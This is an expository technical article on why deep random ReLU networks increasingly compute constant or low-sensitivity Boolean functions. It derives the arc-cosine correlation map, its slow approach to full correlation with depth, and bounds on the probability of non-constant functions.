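# Depth and the collapse of random ReLU networks toward constant and low-sensitivity functions

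## Random ReLU networks as random Boolean functions

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, built from layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The parameters start out random, and training adjusts them until the outputs match a set of examples. Even before training, a network that takes strings of bits and outputs yes or no computes a Boolean function, so one can ask which Boolean functions random parameters tend to produce.

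As a random ReLU network gets deeper, it becomes more likely to give the same output for every input, and flipping one input bit becomes less likely to change the output. This interests people who study generalisation, meaning success on examples not seen in training, because training starts from a random network and may easily reach the functions that random parameters often produce.

### The network and its truth table

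Take n input bits, L hidden layers and N units in each hidden layer. In a fully connected network every unit receives the outputs of all units in the layer below, so for an input x the computation runs

h₁(x) = W₁x + b₁

hₗ(x) = Wₗ ReLU(hₗ₋₁(x)) + bₗ, for l = 2, …, L + 1

f(x) = 1 if the single final number h_{L+1}(x) is above zero, and 0 otherwise.

The entries of each W are the weights, and the entries of each b are the bias terms, which are unrelated to a bias toward certain kinds of functions. All are independent Gaussian draws with mean zero. Each weight has variance σ_w² divided by the width of the layer below (n for the first layer, N after that), so the sums don't grow with layer width. Each bias term has variance σ_b².

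One draw of the parameters fixes one network. Running all 2^n inputs through it fills in a truth table with 2^n rows, and there are 2^(2^n) possible tables: 256 for three bits, about 3.4 × 10^38 for seven. A fresh draw may give a different table or the same one again. The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that a draw computes the function f. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, write it as an integral over all parameter settings θ, weighted by their density p(θ):

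P(f) = ∫ 1[the network with parameters θ computes f] p(θ) dθ

P(f) measures how much of parameter space produces f. A small change to the weights usually leaves the truth table unchanged, so each function that occurs corresponds to a whole region, and these regions need not be similar in size.

### Two ways of coding the bits

Input bits can take the values either 0 and 1, or −1 and 1, and this choice changes which functions the network can compute.

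A perceptron (a network with no hidden layers) without a bias term cannot compute a constant function on {−1,1}^n. Its output depends only on the sign of w·x, and w·(−x) = −w·x, so opposite inputs x and −x get opposite outputs. Exactly half the entries in its truth table are therefore 1, whatever the weights. Hidden ReLU layers remove this restriction because ReLU(−z) is not −ReLU(z).

On {0,1}^n, by contrast, the number of inputs that the same perceptron maps to 1 is uniformly distributed over 0, 1, …, 2^n − 1. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* by fixing the sizes of the weights and varying their signs. With two weights of sizes a > b, the sign patterns (+,+), (+,−), (−,+) and (−,−) put 3, 2, 1 and 0 inputs above the threshold. Each pattern, and so each count, has probability 1/4. In general,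 the 2^n sign patterns give 2^n different counts. The constant function 0 requires all weights to be negative, so it has probability 2^−n. The constant function 1 never occurs at any depth, because without bias terms the all-zero input produces exactly zero.

The two codings also differ geometrically. All inputs in {−1,1}^n have length √n, and two random ones are perpendicular on average. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018) chose this coding in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* because equal lengths make the formulas much simpler. Inputs in {0,1}^n have unequal lengths and are never more than 90 degrees apart. For large n, two random ones are about 60 degrees apart, so they are already more alike before the first layer.

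The extra similarity under the 0/1 coding comes from an implicit bias term. If x = (s + 1)/2, with s in {−1,1}^n, then w·x equals half of w·s plus half the sum of the weights. The second term is the same for every input and has the same variance as the first. Mozeika, Li and Saad (2020), in *Space of Functions Computed by Deep-Layered Machines*, deliberately do something similar by appending a constant 1 to a ±1 input. A result that holds "without bias terms" in one coding may therefore fail in the other.

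### Class count, entropy and sensitivity

There are 2^(2^n) possible functions, so listing P(f) is infeasible beyond a few input bits, and a small set of summary statistics has to represent the function.

The class count T is the number of inputs that f maps to 1. The entropy H(f) turns this into a measure of balance. With p = T/2^n,

H(f) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 for a constant function and 1 when the two outputs are equally common.

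Unlike these two numbers, sensitivity depends on where the ones sit in the table. O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, defines the influence of a bit as the fraction of inputs at which flipping that bit changes the output. The influences of all n bits add up to the average sensitivity, which is the expected number of single-bit flips, out of n, that change the output at a random input.

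A function can have low average sensitivity simply because it is nearly constant. The normalised sensitivity corrects for this by dividing the average sensitivity by 2p(1 − p), the chance that two independent random inputs get different outputs. For example, the AND of three bits, which is 1 on a single input, has an average sensitivity of 0.75, half that of the three-bit majority function, but its normalised sensitivity is 3.4, compared with 3 for majority. The normalised sensitivity of any non-constant function is at least 2, the value for a function that copies one input bit.

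The table gives these numbers for three functions of three bits: the constant 0, majority (1 when at least two bits are on) and parity (1 when an odd number are on). The last two columns give P(f) for a network with no hidden layers and no bias terms.

| Function | T | H(f) | Average sensitivity | Normalised sensitivity | P(f) on {−1,1}³ | P(f) on {0,1}³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0.125 |
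| Majority | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.044 | 0 |
| Parity | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Majority and parity on three bits have the same class count and the same entropy, but most people would call majority much smoother. Flipping a bit changes the majority only when the other two bits disagree, which happens half the time, whereas flipping any bit always changes the parity.

The probability of majority is 0.044 because the weights give majority on {−1,1}³ when each is smaller than the sum of the other two, and the directions that satisfy this condition cover 4.4 percent of the sphere. The seven functions obtained by negating some of majority's inputs each have the same probability. The six functions that copy or negate a single bit account for the remaining 65 percent. No network without a hidden layer can compute parity.

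### What a uniformly random table looks like

Whether a random network's functions are unusual depends on what they are compared with. The natural baseline is a truth table with each row filled in by a fair coin flip, which makes all 2^(2^n) Boolean functions of n inputs equally likely.

Only two of those functions are constant. For n = 7, the chance of drawing either is 2^−127, or about 6 × 10^−39. The number of rows in each class is usually close to half the table (64 for seven bits, with a standard deviation of about six), so the entropy is nearly always close to 1. Flipping an input bit moves to another row whose output was drawn independently, so each flip changes the output with probability 1/2 and the expected average sensitivity is n/2.

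Even without depth, a random perceptron on {0,1}^7 is skewed toward the constant function 0, which it computes with probability 1/128. Depth adds to this skew, at least when inputs are coded as 0 and 1.

### Very wide networks

Most of the theory concerns the infinite-width limit, in which N grows while the depth stays fixed. Suppose all the parameters up to the last hidden layer have been drawn. The output on any input is then a sum of N Gaussian weights, each multiplied by the activity of one hidden unit, plus a Gaussian bias term. So the outputs on all 2^n inputs are jointly Gaussian, with covariances that are averages over the N units. Those averages still depend on the earlier random weights, but as N grows they settle down to fixed values, for the same reason that the share of heads settles down in a long run of coin tosses. What is left is a Gaussian process: one Gaussian number z(x)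 per input, with mean zero and a fixed covariance matrix K. The prior over functions becomes

P(f) = Pr[ z(x) > 0 exactly where f(x) = 1 ], with z drawn from Normal(0, K).

Mozeika and colleagues reached this formula with a method from statistical physics that follows all 2^n inputs through the layers together.

The output depends only on the sign of z, so the scale of z doesn't matter, and only the correlations between inputs do. Let c be the correlation between two inputs' signals at some layer, and let θ be the angle with cos θ = c. Sheppard showed that two Gaussians with correlation c have different signs with probability θ/π, and O'Donnell proves this in a few lines. The outputs therefore differ with probability 1/2 when c = 0 and never differ when c = 1, since the two signals then coincide.

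On {−1,1}^n, the correlation depends only on how many bits two inputs differ in, so all pairs that differ in one bit share the same θ, and the expected average sensitivity is nθ/π. The three-bit perceptron is a useful check on this formula because the Gaussian statement is exact when there are no hidden layers. Neighbouring inputs have c = 1/3, so the expected average sensitivity is 3 × arccos(1/3)/π ≈ 1.18. This matches the average from the probabilities found earlier, where 35 percent of draws have sensitivity 1.5 and 65 percent have sensitivity 1. The uniform baseline for three bits is 1.5.

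In this limit, if every correlation c equals 1, all the z(x) are the same number, so the table is all ones or all zeros and the network computes a constant function.

### The 2018 sampling study

The question about depth grew out of the puzzle of why neural networks generalise. They often have far more parameters than training examples, and classical learning theory predicts that such models will fit noise and generalise badly, but mostly they don't. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, proposed that P(f), which is set before training, largely explains why.

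They tested the idea on a network with seven input bits, coded 0/1, and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. They sampled its parameters up to ten billion times and counted how often each truth table appeared. The frequencies followed Zipf's law, with the r-th most common function having probability close to 1/(r ln 2^128), or about 1/(89r). This formula has no fitted constants. Replacing Gaussian parameters with uniform ones, or changing their variance, barely changed the frequencies.

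Taken at face value, the law gives the top function about 1 percent of the draws and the top million functions about 16 percent together. Under the uniform baseline, a million functions would together receive a fraction of about 3 × 10^−33 of the draws. The skew is enormous, but at two hidden layers a few functions are still far from accounting for nearly all the draws. Ten billion draws cannot reveal probabilities much below 10^−10, so most of the 39 orders of magnitude that the authors infer for P(f) is extrapolation.

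The common functions were simple. The main measure of simplicity was Lempel–Ziv complexity, which counts the new patterns a compression algorithm finds as it reads the function's truth table as a string of bits. Results were similar for entropy, for the length of the shortest Boolean expression found, and for a measure based on bit flips.

An appendix reports results from a million draws each for networks with zero, one, two, five and eight hidden layers. Complex functions became more frequent from zero to two layers, probably because a perceptron, which has no hidden layers, cannot compute most of them. Beyond two layers, the range of functions the networks could compute barely changed, and the distribution shifted toward lower complexity.

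Valle Pérez and colleagues used algorithmic information theory to argue for a link between probability and simplicity, but their argument explains little about the effect of depth. Mingard and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that it describes what a skew should look like if there is one, and that it depends only weakly on the network. Later work therefore focused on quantities that can be calculated. Mingard's group proved that adding ReLU layers to very wide networks lowers the average entropy, and De Palma and colleagues proved that a typical random network's output stays the same after many bit flips in the input.

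### A preference for simplicity, or a loss of information

Depth strengthens the prior's bias toward simple functions, which arguably should help because real data tend to have structure. Mingard and colleagues argued in 2023 that networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor strong enough to offset the exponential growth in the number of functions as complexity rises. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) also treats the skew toward simple functions as a recurring finding about modern architectures. However, *Solomonoff induction* (2026) notes that any predictor favours what is simple under some scheme of description, so the substantive assumptions are in the choice of prior.

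The other reading is that depth destroys information. Layer by layer, the signals from different inputs become more alike until the output can no longer depend on the input. The resulting function is simple only as a by-product of this loss, and it is useless for any task that has two kinds of answer. Mingard and colleagues themselves raised the possibility that batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's signals across a group of inputs, may improve generalisation partly by making constant functions less likely, which would fit this view.

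Both readings predict the shift toward low complexity in the 2018 data, since a constant table has the lowest possible complexity. They differ on the functions that are not constant. Two examples with different labels rule out both constants, so the remaining probability is spread over the other tables. The favourable reading gains support if depth also moves that probability toward simpler functions, but very little if depth mostly shrinks it.

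Even a clear answer about the prior would not settle what training does. *Deep lifts* (2026) cites 2024 work by Peleg and Hein in which widening a network helped when gradient descent found the solution but not when random sampling did.

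## How a ReLU layer makes two inputs more alike

In the infinite-width limit, the prior over functions depends only on how strongly the final signals of different inputs correlate. Each layer changes the correlation between two inputs' signals by a fixed rule. For ReLU without bias terms, the rule is short enough to derive in full, and it raises every correlation below 1.

### The correlation map

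Before applying ReLU, a hidden unit receives a number u for input x and a number v for input y. In a very wide network without bias terms, u and v are jointly Gaussian over the random draw of the weights, with mean zero and correlation c. Neal showed this for networks with one hidden layer in 1995, and Lee et al. and Matthews et al. extended it to deep networks in 2018.

We can rescale u and v to variance 1 without loss of generality, because ReLU(au) = a ReLU(u) for any positive a. Scaling up an input makes the signal longer but doesn't change its direction. The unequal lengths of inputs in {0,1}^n therefore don't matter here, except that the all-zero input has no direction.

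The next layer takes weighted sums of the ReLU outputs, using new weights of variance σ_w²/N. The sums for x and y have covariance σ_w² E[ReLU(u) ReLU(v)]. Each has variance σ_w² E[ReLU(u)²], which is σ_w²/2 because ReLU sets half of a symmetric distribution to zero. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the new correlation:

c' = 2 E[ReLU(u) ReLU(v)]

The weight scale σ_w cancels, so it has no influence on how alike two inputs become, as long as there are no bias terms.

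The average is easiest to find with a picture. Draw two arrows of length 1 in a plane, X and Y, with the angle θ = arccos c between them. Add a random Gaussian vector in the same plane, with length r and at an angle φ from X. Its inner products with X and Y are

u = r cos φ and v = r cos(φ − θ),

which have the right variances and the right correlation. Each of these numbers is positive for half of all directions φ. They are both positive only in a wedge of directions π − θ wide, from φ = θ − π/2 to φ = π/2, and outside the wedge at least one ReLU output is zero. All directions are equally likely and r² has mean 2, so

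c' = (2/π) ∫ cos φ cos(φ − θ) dφ, taken over the wedge.

The integrand equals ½ cos θ + ½ cos(2φ − θ). The part with cos θ is constant, so it contributes in proportion to the width of the wedge and gives (π − θ) cos θ / π. The part with cos(2φ − θ) oscillates. Over the full circle it would cancel out, but over the wedge it leaves sin θ / π. Adding them up,

c' = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π = [√(1 − c²) + (π − arccos c) c] / π.

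Cho and Saul (2009), in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, derived this formula while looking for new kernels, the similarity functions that classifiers such as support vector machines use to compare two inputs. Their "arc-cosine kernels" give the similarity that two inputs would have inside a very wide layer with random weights, and one of these kernels corresponds to a ReLU layer. They also noted that deeper networks need no new integral, because the angle that comes out of one layer goes back into the formula for the next.

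### Why the correlation always rises

The correlation c is the average of the product uv. Units add to it when u and v have the same sign and subtract from it when the signs differ. By symmetry, units where both are negative add as much as units where both are positive.

ReLU sets the product to zero wherever both numbers are negative, which halves the contribution of the units that agree. The factor 2 in the formula for c' restores it. Where the signs differ, ReLU also sets the product to zero, because one of the two numbers is negative. There the lost contribution was negative, and nothing replaces it. So the correlation rises by exactly the amount that the disagreeing units used to subtract:

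c' − c = E[ |uv| over units where the signs differ ] = (sin θ − θ cos θ) / π

A ReLU layer increases the correlation between two inputs whenever the angle between them is above zero. The increase is largest for opposite inputs (v = −u), whose correlation rises from −1 to 0 in a single layer because no unit is active for both.

The rise can also be explained by the mean of the ReLU outputs, which is the same for every input. This mean is positive because the outputs are never negative. For a Gaussian of variance 1, the mean output is 1/√(2π), about 0.40, and the mean square is 1/2. The square of the mean is therefore 1/π, or about 32 percent, of the mean square. When the next layer multiplies this common part by its random weights, each unit receives a random offset that is the same for all inputs. This offset acts like the implicit bias term in the 0/1 coding, except that every ReLU layer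 adds a new one.

For perpendicular inputs, u and v are independent, so their ReLU outputs share only the common mean, and c' is exactly 1/π. The mean also accounts for the whole rise in correlation for positively correlated pairs. An ordinary ReLU layer raises the correlation from c = 0.5 to c' = 0.61, but subtracting the mean output from every unit would give c' = 0.43, which is lower than the original correlation. For negatively correlated pairs, the mean explains only part of the rise. Without it, the correlation between opposite inputs would still rise from −1 to about −0.47.

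The growing correlation comes from ReLU in particular, not from depth alone. A linear layer averages over the full circle of directions instead of the wedge, which gives c' = c, so adding very wide linear layers without bias terms leaves P(f) unchanged. A layer that outputs only the sign of each number gives c' = (2/π) arcsin c, which lowers a correlation of 0.5 to 0.33. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) found in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* that layers using tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, can make inputs perpendicular if the weights are large.

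### Ten layers worked out

The table shows the effect of applying the map ten times to two pairs of inputs from {−1,1}^n. One pair is perpendicular, like two typical inputs. The other pair differs in one bit out of seven, so its correlation starts at 1 − 2/7.

| ReLU layers passed | c, perpendicular pair | θ, perpendicular pair | c, one bit of seven flipped | θ, one bit of seven flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
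| 0 | 0 | 90.0° | 0.714 | 44.4° |
| 1 | 0.318 | 71.4° | 0.761 | 40.5° |
| 2 | 0.494 | 60.4° | 0.796 | 37.2° |
| 3 | 0.605 | 52.8° | 0.824 | 34.5° |
| 4 | 0.681 | 47.1° | 0.847 | 32.2° |
| 5 | 0.736 | 42.6° | 0.865 | 30.1° |
| 6 | 0.777 | 39.0° | 0.880 | 28.4° |
| 7 | 0.809 | 36.0° | 0.892 | 26.8° |
| 8 | 0.834 | 33.4° | 0.903 | 25.4° |
| 9 | 0.855 | 31.3° | 0.912 | 24.2° |
| 10 | 0.872 | 29.4° | 0.920 | 23.1° |

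Opposite inputs need no column of their own. They reach 0 after one layer and then follow the perpendicular pair one layer behind.

Most of the change comes in the early layers. The cosine of the angle between the perpendicular pair rises by 0.318 in the first layer and by only 0.017 in the tenth. In the table, this pair takes two ReLU layers to reach an angle of about 60 degrees, which is where two random inputs in {0,1}^n start.

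The perpendicular pair and the one-bit pair also become hard to tell apart. Their angles differ by 46 degrees at the input and by 6 degrees after ten layers. By then, the correlation between two signals depends only weakly on how many bits the inputs differ in.

### The slow approach to 1

Repeated ReLU layers bring every pair toward c = 1, and the map also determines how fast. For small θ, sin θ − θ cos θ is about θ³/3, so one layer raises c by about θ³/(3π). Since c = cos θ is about 1 − θ²/2, a small decrease in the angle raises c by θ times that decrease. The angle must therefore shrink by about θ²/(3π):

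θ' ≈ θ − θ²/(3π)

Taking reciprocals makes this easy to sum over layers. To leading order 1/θ' = 1/θ + 1/(3π), so every layer adds the same amount to 1/θ. After L layers,

1/θ_L ≈ 1/θ₀ + L/(3π).

For large L the starting angle θ₀ stops mattering, which leaves

θ_L ≈ 3π/L and 1 − c_L ≈ 9π²/(2L²) ≈ 44/L².

*On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* (Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau, 2019) gives a full proof of the law for 1 − c. *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Jakub and Nica, 2023) restates the law in terms of the angle and shows that the angle shrinks faster in networks of finite width.

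The limiting formula is inaccurate at ordinary depths. At ten layers, 3π/L is 54 degrees, nearly twice the 29 degrees in the table. Keeping the term 1/θ₀ improves the estimate to 34 degrees. Even at a hundred layers, the map gives 1 − c ≈ 0.0036 for two inputs that started out perpendicular, while the limiting formula gives 0.0044. The formula overestimates the angle partly because each layer adds slightly more than 1/(3π) to 1/θ, and the total excess grows like the logarithm of L.

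Pairs that start closer together take more layers to halve their angle. By the formula with 1/θ₀, halving a small angle takes about 3π/θ₀ layers, because 1/θ must double. The perpendicular pair in the table falls below half its starting angle by the fifth layer. Two inputs in {−1,1}^100 that differ in one bit start 11.5 degrees apart and need about 46 layers to halve that angle. In general, two inputs in {−1,1}^n that differ in one bit start about 2/√n radians apart, so halving the angle takes roughly 4.7√n layers.

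### A slope of exactly 1

Close pairs are slow because of the slope of the map at c = 1. Hayou's group obtained the slope by differentiating the formula for c':

dc'/dc = 1/2 + arcsin(c)/π = 1 − θ/π

This is the fraction of units at which u and v have the same sign. It is 0 for opposite inputs, 1/2 for perpendicular ones, and 1 when c = 1.

Near c = 1, the slope is the factor by which one layer multiplies the gap 1 − c. A slope of 0.9 would shrink the gap by 10 percent per layer, and a slope of 1.1 would widen it by 10 percent. A slope of 1 leaves the gap unchanged to leading order, so any shrinking must come from smaller terms.

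The 1 comes from how ReLU acts on two nearly identical inputs. It zeroes almost the same half of the units for both, which halves the squared length of each signal and of the difference between them, so the difference stays the same size relative to the signals. Cho and Saul (2011), in *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification*, found the same thing geometrically. The ReLU kernel maps the input space onto a surface in a way that is highly nonlinear but preserves short distances exactly.

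The exception is the units that are on for one input and off for the other, which make up a fraction θ/π of the layer. A unit can only switch between two close inputs if it is near zero for both, so u and v are both of order θ in these units. The product |uv| is then of order θ², and its contribution to the average over the whole layer is of order θ³. The gap 1 − c is of order θ², so the fraction of the gap that a layer removes is proportional to θ and goes to zero as the inputs get closer.

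Stacking layers multiplies their slopes, so a stack of layers that each have slope 1 also has slope 1. At any fixed depth, inputs that are close enough therefore keep nearly the same correlation. This agrees with De Palma and colleagues' result that the slope for a whole ReLU network is never more than 1, with or without bias terms. They contrast this with tanh networks, where some weight and bias scales make the slope grow exponentially with depth.

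The slope at c = 1 became the standard diagnostic for random networks in 2016, when Poole's group wrote down the correlation map for a general activation function (the fixed nonlinear function that each unit applies) and used the slope to test stability. Nearby inputs merge if the slope is below 1 and separate if it is above 1. In simulations of tanh networks with 1,000 units per layer, the correlations followed the predicted curves, typically settling after about 20 layers.

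Later that year, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, turned the slope into a depth. If a layer multiplies the remaining gap by χ, the gap falls like e^(−L/ξ), with

ξ = −1/ln χ.

For χ = 0.9 this depth scale is about 9.5 layers. It grows without limit as χ approaches 1, the boundary that this literature calls the edge of chaos. ReLU networks without bias terms have χ = 1, where the exponential formula no longer gives a rate.

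Hayou's group worked out what happens there. For ReLU,

(1 − c') ≈ (1 − c) − (2√2/(3π)) (1 − c)^(3/2),

which is the θ³/(3π) from before, written in terms of c. The power 3/2 comes from the kink in ReLU at zero. For smooth functions such as tanh, the correction at the edge of chaos is proportional to (1 − c)², which is much smaller near c = 1, and the gap falls only like 1/L. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, derives the same 1/L behaviour for smooth functions and likewise notes that a kink changes the power. At large depth, then, ReLU makes inputs alike faster than tanh does on this boundary, though both are far slower than the exponential approach away from it.

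Skip connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, don't change the 1/L² law either. Hayou's group showed that in a simple ReLU network they make the constant larger, because each layer moves the correlation only part of the way from c to c'. If the added branch has σ_w² = 2, the correlation moves half as far per layer, and the gap at large depth is four times as wide.

### How much information survives

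Depth squeezes the angles between inputs into a narrow range, but the map from c to c' is strictly increasing, so a pair that starts out closer than another pair stays closer at every depth. In the infinite-width limit, one could run the map backwards and recover the original angle exactly. A correlation close to 1 therefore does not by itself mean that the network has lost the difference between two inputs.

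Cho and Saul's experiments from 2009 suggest that a classifier can still use these compressed angles. They trained support vector machines, using kernels with one to six layers, on two sets of small greyscale images. One task was to decide whether a rectangle was wider than it was tall, and the other was whether a white region was convex. The multilayer kernels often had lower error rates than the single-layer ones, but the results were good only when the upper layers used the ReLU kernel. They suspected that this was because the ReLU kernel preserves the length of its inputs.

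This is some evidence that depth doesn't simply destroy information, at least for a handful of layers. But a support vector machine has advantages over a random network. Training on the labels can give small differences a large weight, and Cho and Saul computed their kernels exactly, without the random fluctuations of a finite layer. A random network's weights are drawn before any labels are available, and whatever differences remain between inputs can affect its output only through the sign of a single number.

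## Why deep random networks mostly compute constant functions

Each ReLU layer makes the signals of different inputs more alike, and the network's output for each input depends only on the sign of one final number. In the infinite-width limit, two inputs whose final signals are at an angle θ get different outputs with probability θ/π. On {−1,1}^n without bias terms, two perpendicular inputs get different outputs in half of random networks with no hidden layers, in 24 percent of those with five and in 16 percent of those with ten. The average of θ/π over all pairs of inputs equals the average of 2p(1 − p) over random networks, where p = T/2^n is the fraction of inputs mapped to 1. This average falls with depth, so truth tables become more lopsided.

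With seven input bits, a network computes a constant function only if its final numbers for all 128 inputs have the same sign, which requires much more than agreement between two inputs. Most deep random networks meet this condition because the disagreements are concentrated in a minority of networks. If they were spread evenly, every network would have a few inputs whose sign differed from the rest, and none would be constant.

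### A shared number and a spread

A simplified model explains the concentration. Suppose every pair of inputs had the same correlation c. The final numbers could then be written as

z(x) = √c · g + √(1 − c) · e(x),

where g is a standard Gaussian shared by all inputs, and the e(x) are independent standard Gaussians, one per input. The 2^n numbers form a cluster around √c · g, and the network is constant when the whole cluster lies on one side of zero. As c approaches 1 the cluster shrinks, so it straddles zero only if g happens to be small. Otherwise the sign of g settles the output for every input at once, and each constant gets half of the probability.

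The model also predicts the distribution of T. An input gets output 1 when e(x) is above −g√(c/(1 − c)). At c = 1/2 this threshold is −g, which is one more draw from the same distribution as the e(x). The threshold is therefore equally likely to have any rank among them, so all values of T are equally likely. If c is below 1/2, the threshold varies less than the e(x), and T is concentrated around half the table. If c is above 1/2, the threshold varies more, and the distribution of T is U-shaped, with its peaks at the two constant functions.

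The flat case matches a real network, the perceptron on {0,1}^n. Two random inputs are about 60 degrees apart, so c ≈ 1/2. Mingard and colleagues proved that the perceptron's class count is exactly uniform for any distribution of weights that stays the same when individual weights change sign. The true correlations vary from pair to pair, but the model still gives the right probability, 2^−n, for each count from 0 to 2^n − 1.

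The model is only a guide to T, however. It scatters the ones at random over the truth table, which real networks don't do.

### Layers that change nothing, and layers that do

Even when T is uniform, H(f) averages only about 0.72, compared with 0.99 for a uniformly random table with seven input bits. Low entropy also limits complexity. Mingard and colleagues note that a function can be described by listing the inputs that get the rarer output, which takes a formula with at most n · min(T, 2^n − T) − 1 ANDs and ORs. But low complexity doesn't imply low entropy, since a function that copies one input bit has a very short formula and the maximum entropy.

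Hidden layers also let a network compute many more functions. A perceptron with seven inputs can compute at most 2^49 of the 2^128 possible functions. In a network that can compute all 2^128, the probability of T = 64 is divided among about 2.4 × 10^37 functions, while all the probability of T = 0 goes to the constant 0. So even if hidden layers left the distribution of T unchanged, they would make the typical balanced function far less likely relative to the constant.

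In a network of linear layers without ReLU or bias terms, the weight matrices multiply into a single vector w, and the output depends only on the sign of w·x. The first matrix is equally likely to have any orientation, so w is equally likely to point in any direction. Only the direction of w affects the output, so the network has the same prior over functions as a perceptron, whatever its depth and width.

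For networks with ReLU between the layers, Mingard and colleagues give a lower bound of 2^−n on P(T = 0), the probability that the network outputs 0 for every input in {0,1}^n. Their short proof uses the fact that ReLU outputs are never negative, so if all the final weights are negative, no input can produce a positive output. The final weights are all negative with probability 2^−N, where N is the width of the last hidden layer, so this argument gives 2^−n only when that layer has n units. For very wide networks, the bound follows instead from a comparison of correlations, which also yields their main theorem.

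### Expected entropy falls with every layer

The theorem shows that adding a hidden layer to a random network never raises the average of H(f) in the infinite-width limit without bias terms. The average falls if at least one pair of inputs has a correlation below 1. This holds for any finite set of input points, not just bit strings. With bias terms, the result requires either a large enough σ_b or enough layers.

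The proof starts from the correlation map, under which each extra layer raises every correlation below 1. The proof as written covers only non-negative correlations, but the increase, (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π, is also positive for obtuse θ, where the correlation is negative.

The class count T is a sum of 2^n terms, each equal to 1 if z(x) > 0 and 0 otherwise. Multiplying out the q-th power of this sum and averaging gives

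E[T^q] = Σ Pr[ z(x₁) > 0, …, z(x_q) > 0 ],

where the sum runs over all lists of q inputs. Every moment of T is therefore a sum of probabilities that several Gaussians are positive together.

Higher correlations increase these probabilities. For two inputs the probability is 1/2 − θ/(2π), which grows as the angle θ shrinks. For longer lists, Mingard and colleagues raise one correlation at a time while holding the signs of the other numbers fixed. Given the others, the remaining two numbers are still jointly Gaussian, though no longer centred on zero, and a higher correlation still makes them more likely to be positive together. The general result is called Slepian's inequality. Applying it to the list of all inputs shows that a constant function becomes more likely with every added layer.

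What remains is to express entropy through the moments. One of its two terms, in natural logarithms, is

−(1 − p) ln(1 − p) = p − p²/2 − p³/6 − p⁴/12 − …,

where the coefficient of p^k is −1/(k(k − 1)) for k ≥ 2. The average of p is 1/2 at every depth, because each z(x) is positive half the time. The averages of all the higher powers rise, so the average of this term falls. The other term, −p ln p, has the same average, because reversing the sign of every z(x) swaps p and 1 − p without changing any probability. The expected entropy therefore falls. The lemma as printed concludes that it "increases", but only because the authors dropped the minus sign from the definition of entropy.

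The theorem shows that average entropy falls with depth, but not how fast. The fall could be tiny, and it could come from tables becoming slightly more lopsided rather than constant.

### How fast the constants take over

The same Gaussian setting also yields a rate. The bound in this subsection is derived here and does not come from the papers cited.

Pick any input x₀ as a reference, rescale all the final numbers to variance 1, and write g for z(x₀). If θ_x is the angle between the final signals of x₀ and x, then

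z(x) = cos θ_x · g + sin θ_x · w(x),

where each w(x) is a standard Gaussian and all of them together are independent of g. They may be correlated with one another. Once all the angles are below 90 degrees, z(x) and g can have opposite signs only if |g| < tan θ_x · |w(x)|. A non-constant network has at least one such input. It must therefore satisfy |g| < tan θ_max · M, where θ_max is the largest of the angles and M is the largest of the |w(x)|.

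Two standard facts complete the argument. The density of a standard Gaussian never exceeds 1/√(2π), so |g| is below a given number a with probability at most a√(2/π). And the average of M is at most √(2 ln(2^(n+1))), whether or not the w(x) are correlated. Since M and g are independent,

Pr[not constant] ≤ √(2/π) · tan θ_max · √(2 ln(2^(n+1))).

In a deep network, tan θ_max ≈ θ_max ≈ 3π/L. The bound on the chance of a non-constant function is therefore about 25/L for n = 7 and about 8.9√(n + 1)/L for general n. The depth needed to keep that chance below a given level grows only like the square root of n, although every extra bit doubles the size of the truth table. For n = 100, the table has about 10^30 rows and the bound is about 89/L.

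A cruder method is to add up each input's probability of disagreeing with x₀. That gives about 127 × 3/L = 381/L for seven bits and is useless for a hundred bits. The Gaussian argument does better because nearly all the disagreements happen in the same networks, those in which g is close to zero.

The chance of a non-constant function cannot fall much faster than this, because two opposite inputs in {−1,1}^n get different outputs with probability about 3/L. So for any fixed n, the chance shrinks in proportion to 1/L, and only the constant of proportionality remains to be found.

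The model with a shared number gives an estimate of the chance that the function is not constant. In the model, every pair of inputs has the same angle θ, which is nearly true at great depth, where θ is about 3π/L. Let m be the average of the largest of 2^n independent standard Gaussians, and let c = cos θ. The final numbers then span a range about 2m√(1 − c) wide. The chance that this range contains zero is about its width times the density 1/√(2π). Since √(1 − c) is about θ/√2, this chance is about 3√π · m/L. For seven bits, m is about 2.6, so the chance is roughly 14/L.

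The table applies these formulas to {−1,1}^7, with angles taken from the correlation map itself instead of from 3π/L.

| Hidden layers L | θ_max | Lower bound on Pr[not constant] | Estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.1° | 5% | 22% | 43% |
| 100 | 4.9° | 2.7% | 12% | 23% |
| 200 | 2.6° | 1.4% | 6.5% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 0.53° | 0.3% | 1.4% | 2.5% |

Below about 19 layers, the upper bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative. The same argument works on {0,1}^7 if we exclude the all-zero input, for which the network's final number is exactly zero. All the figures assume a network much wider than it is deep. Jakub and Nica warn that the infinite-width limit is a poor approximation when depth and width are comparable, so the last row describes networks with far more than 1,000 units per layer.

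### Sampling seven-bit networks

Mingard and colleagues also measured the distribution of T by sampling networks with seven input bits, 64 units in each hidden layer and σ_w = 1. They chose 64 units because a single hidden layer of that size, with bias terms, can compute every Boolean function of seven bits. Each unit can be set to activate on just one row of the truth table, and the rarer output never occupies more than 64 of the 128 rows. A shortage of balanced functions in the samples therefore reflects their low probability, not a lack of capacity. In the runs without bias terms, σ_w has no effect.

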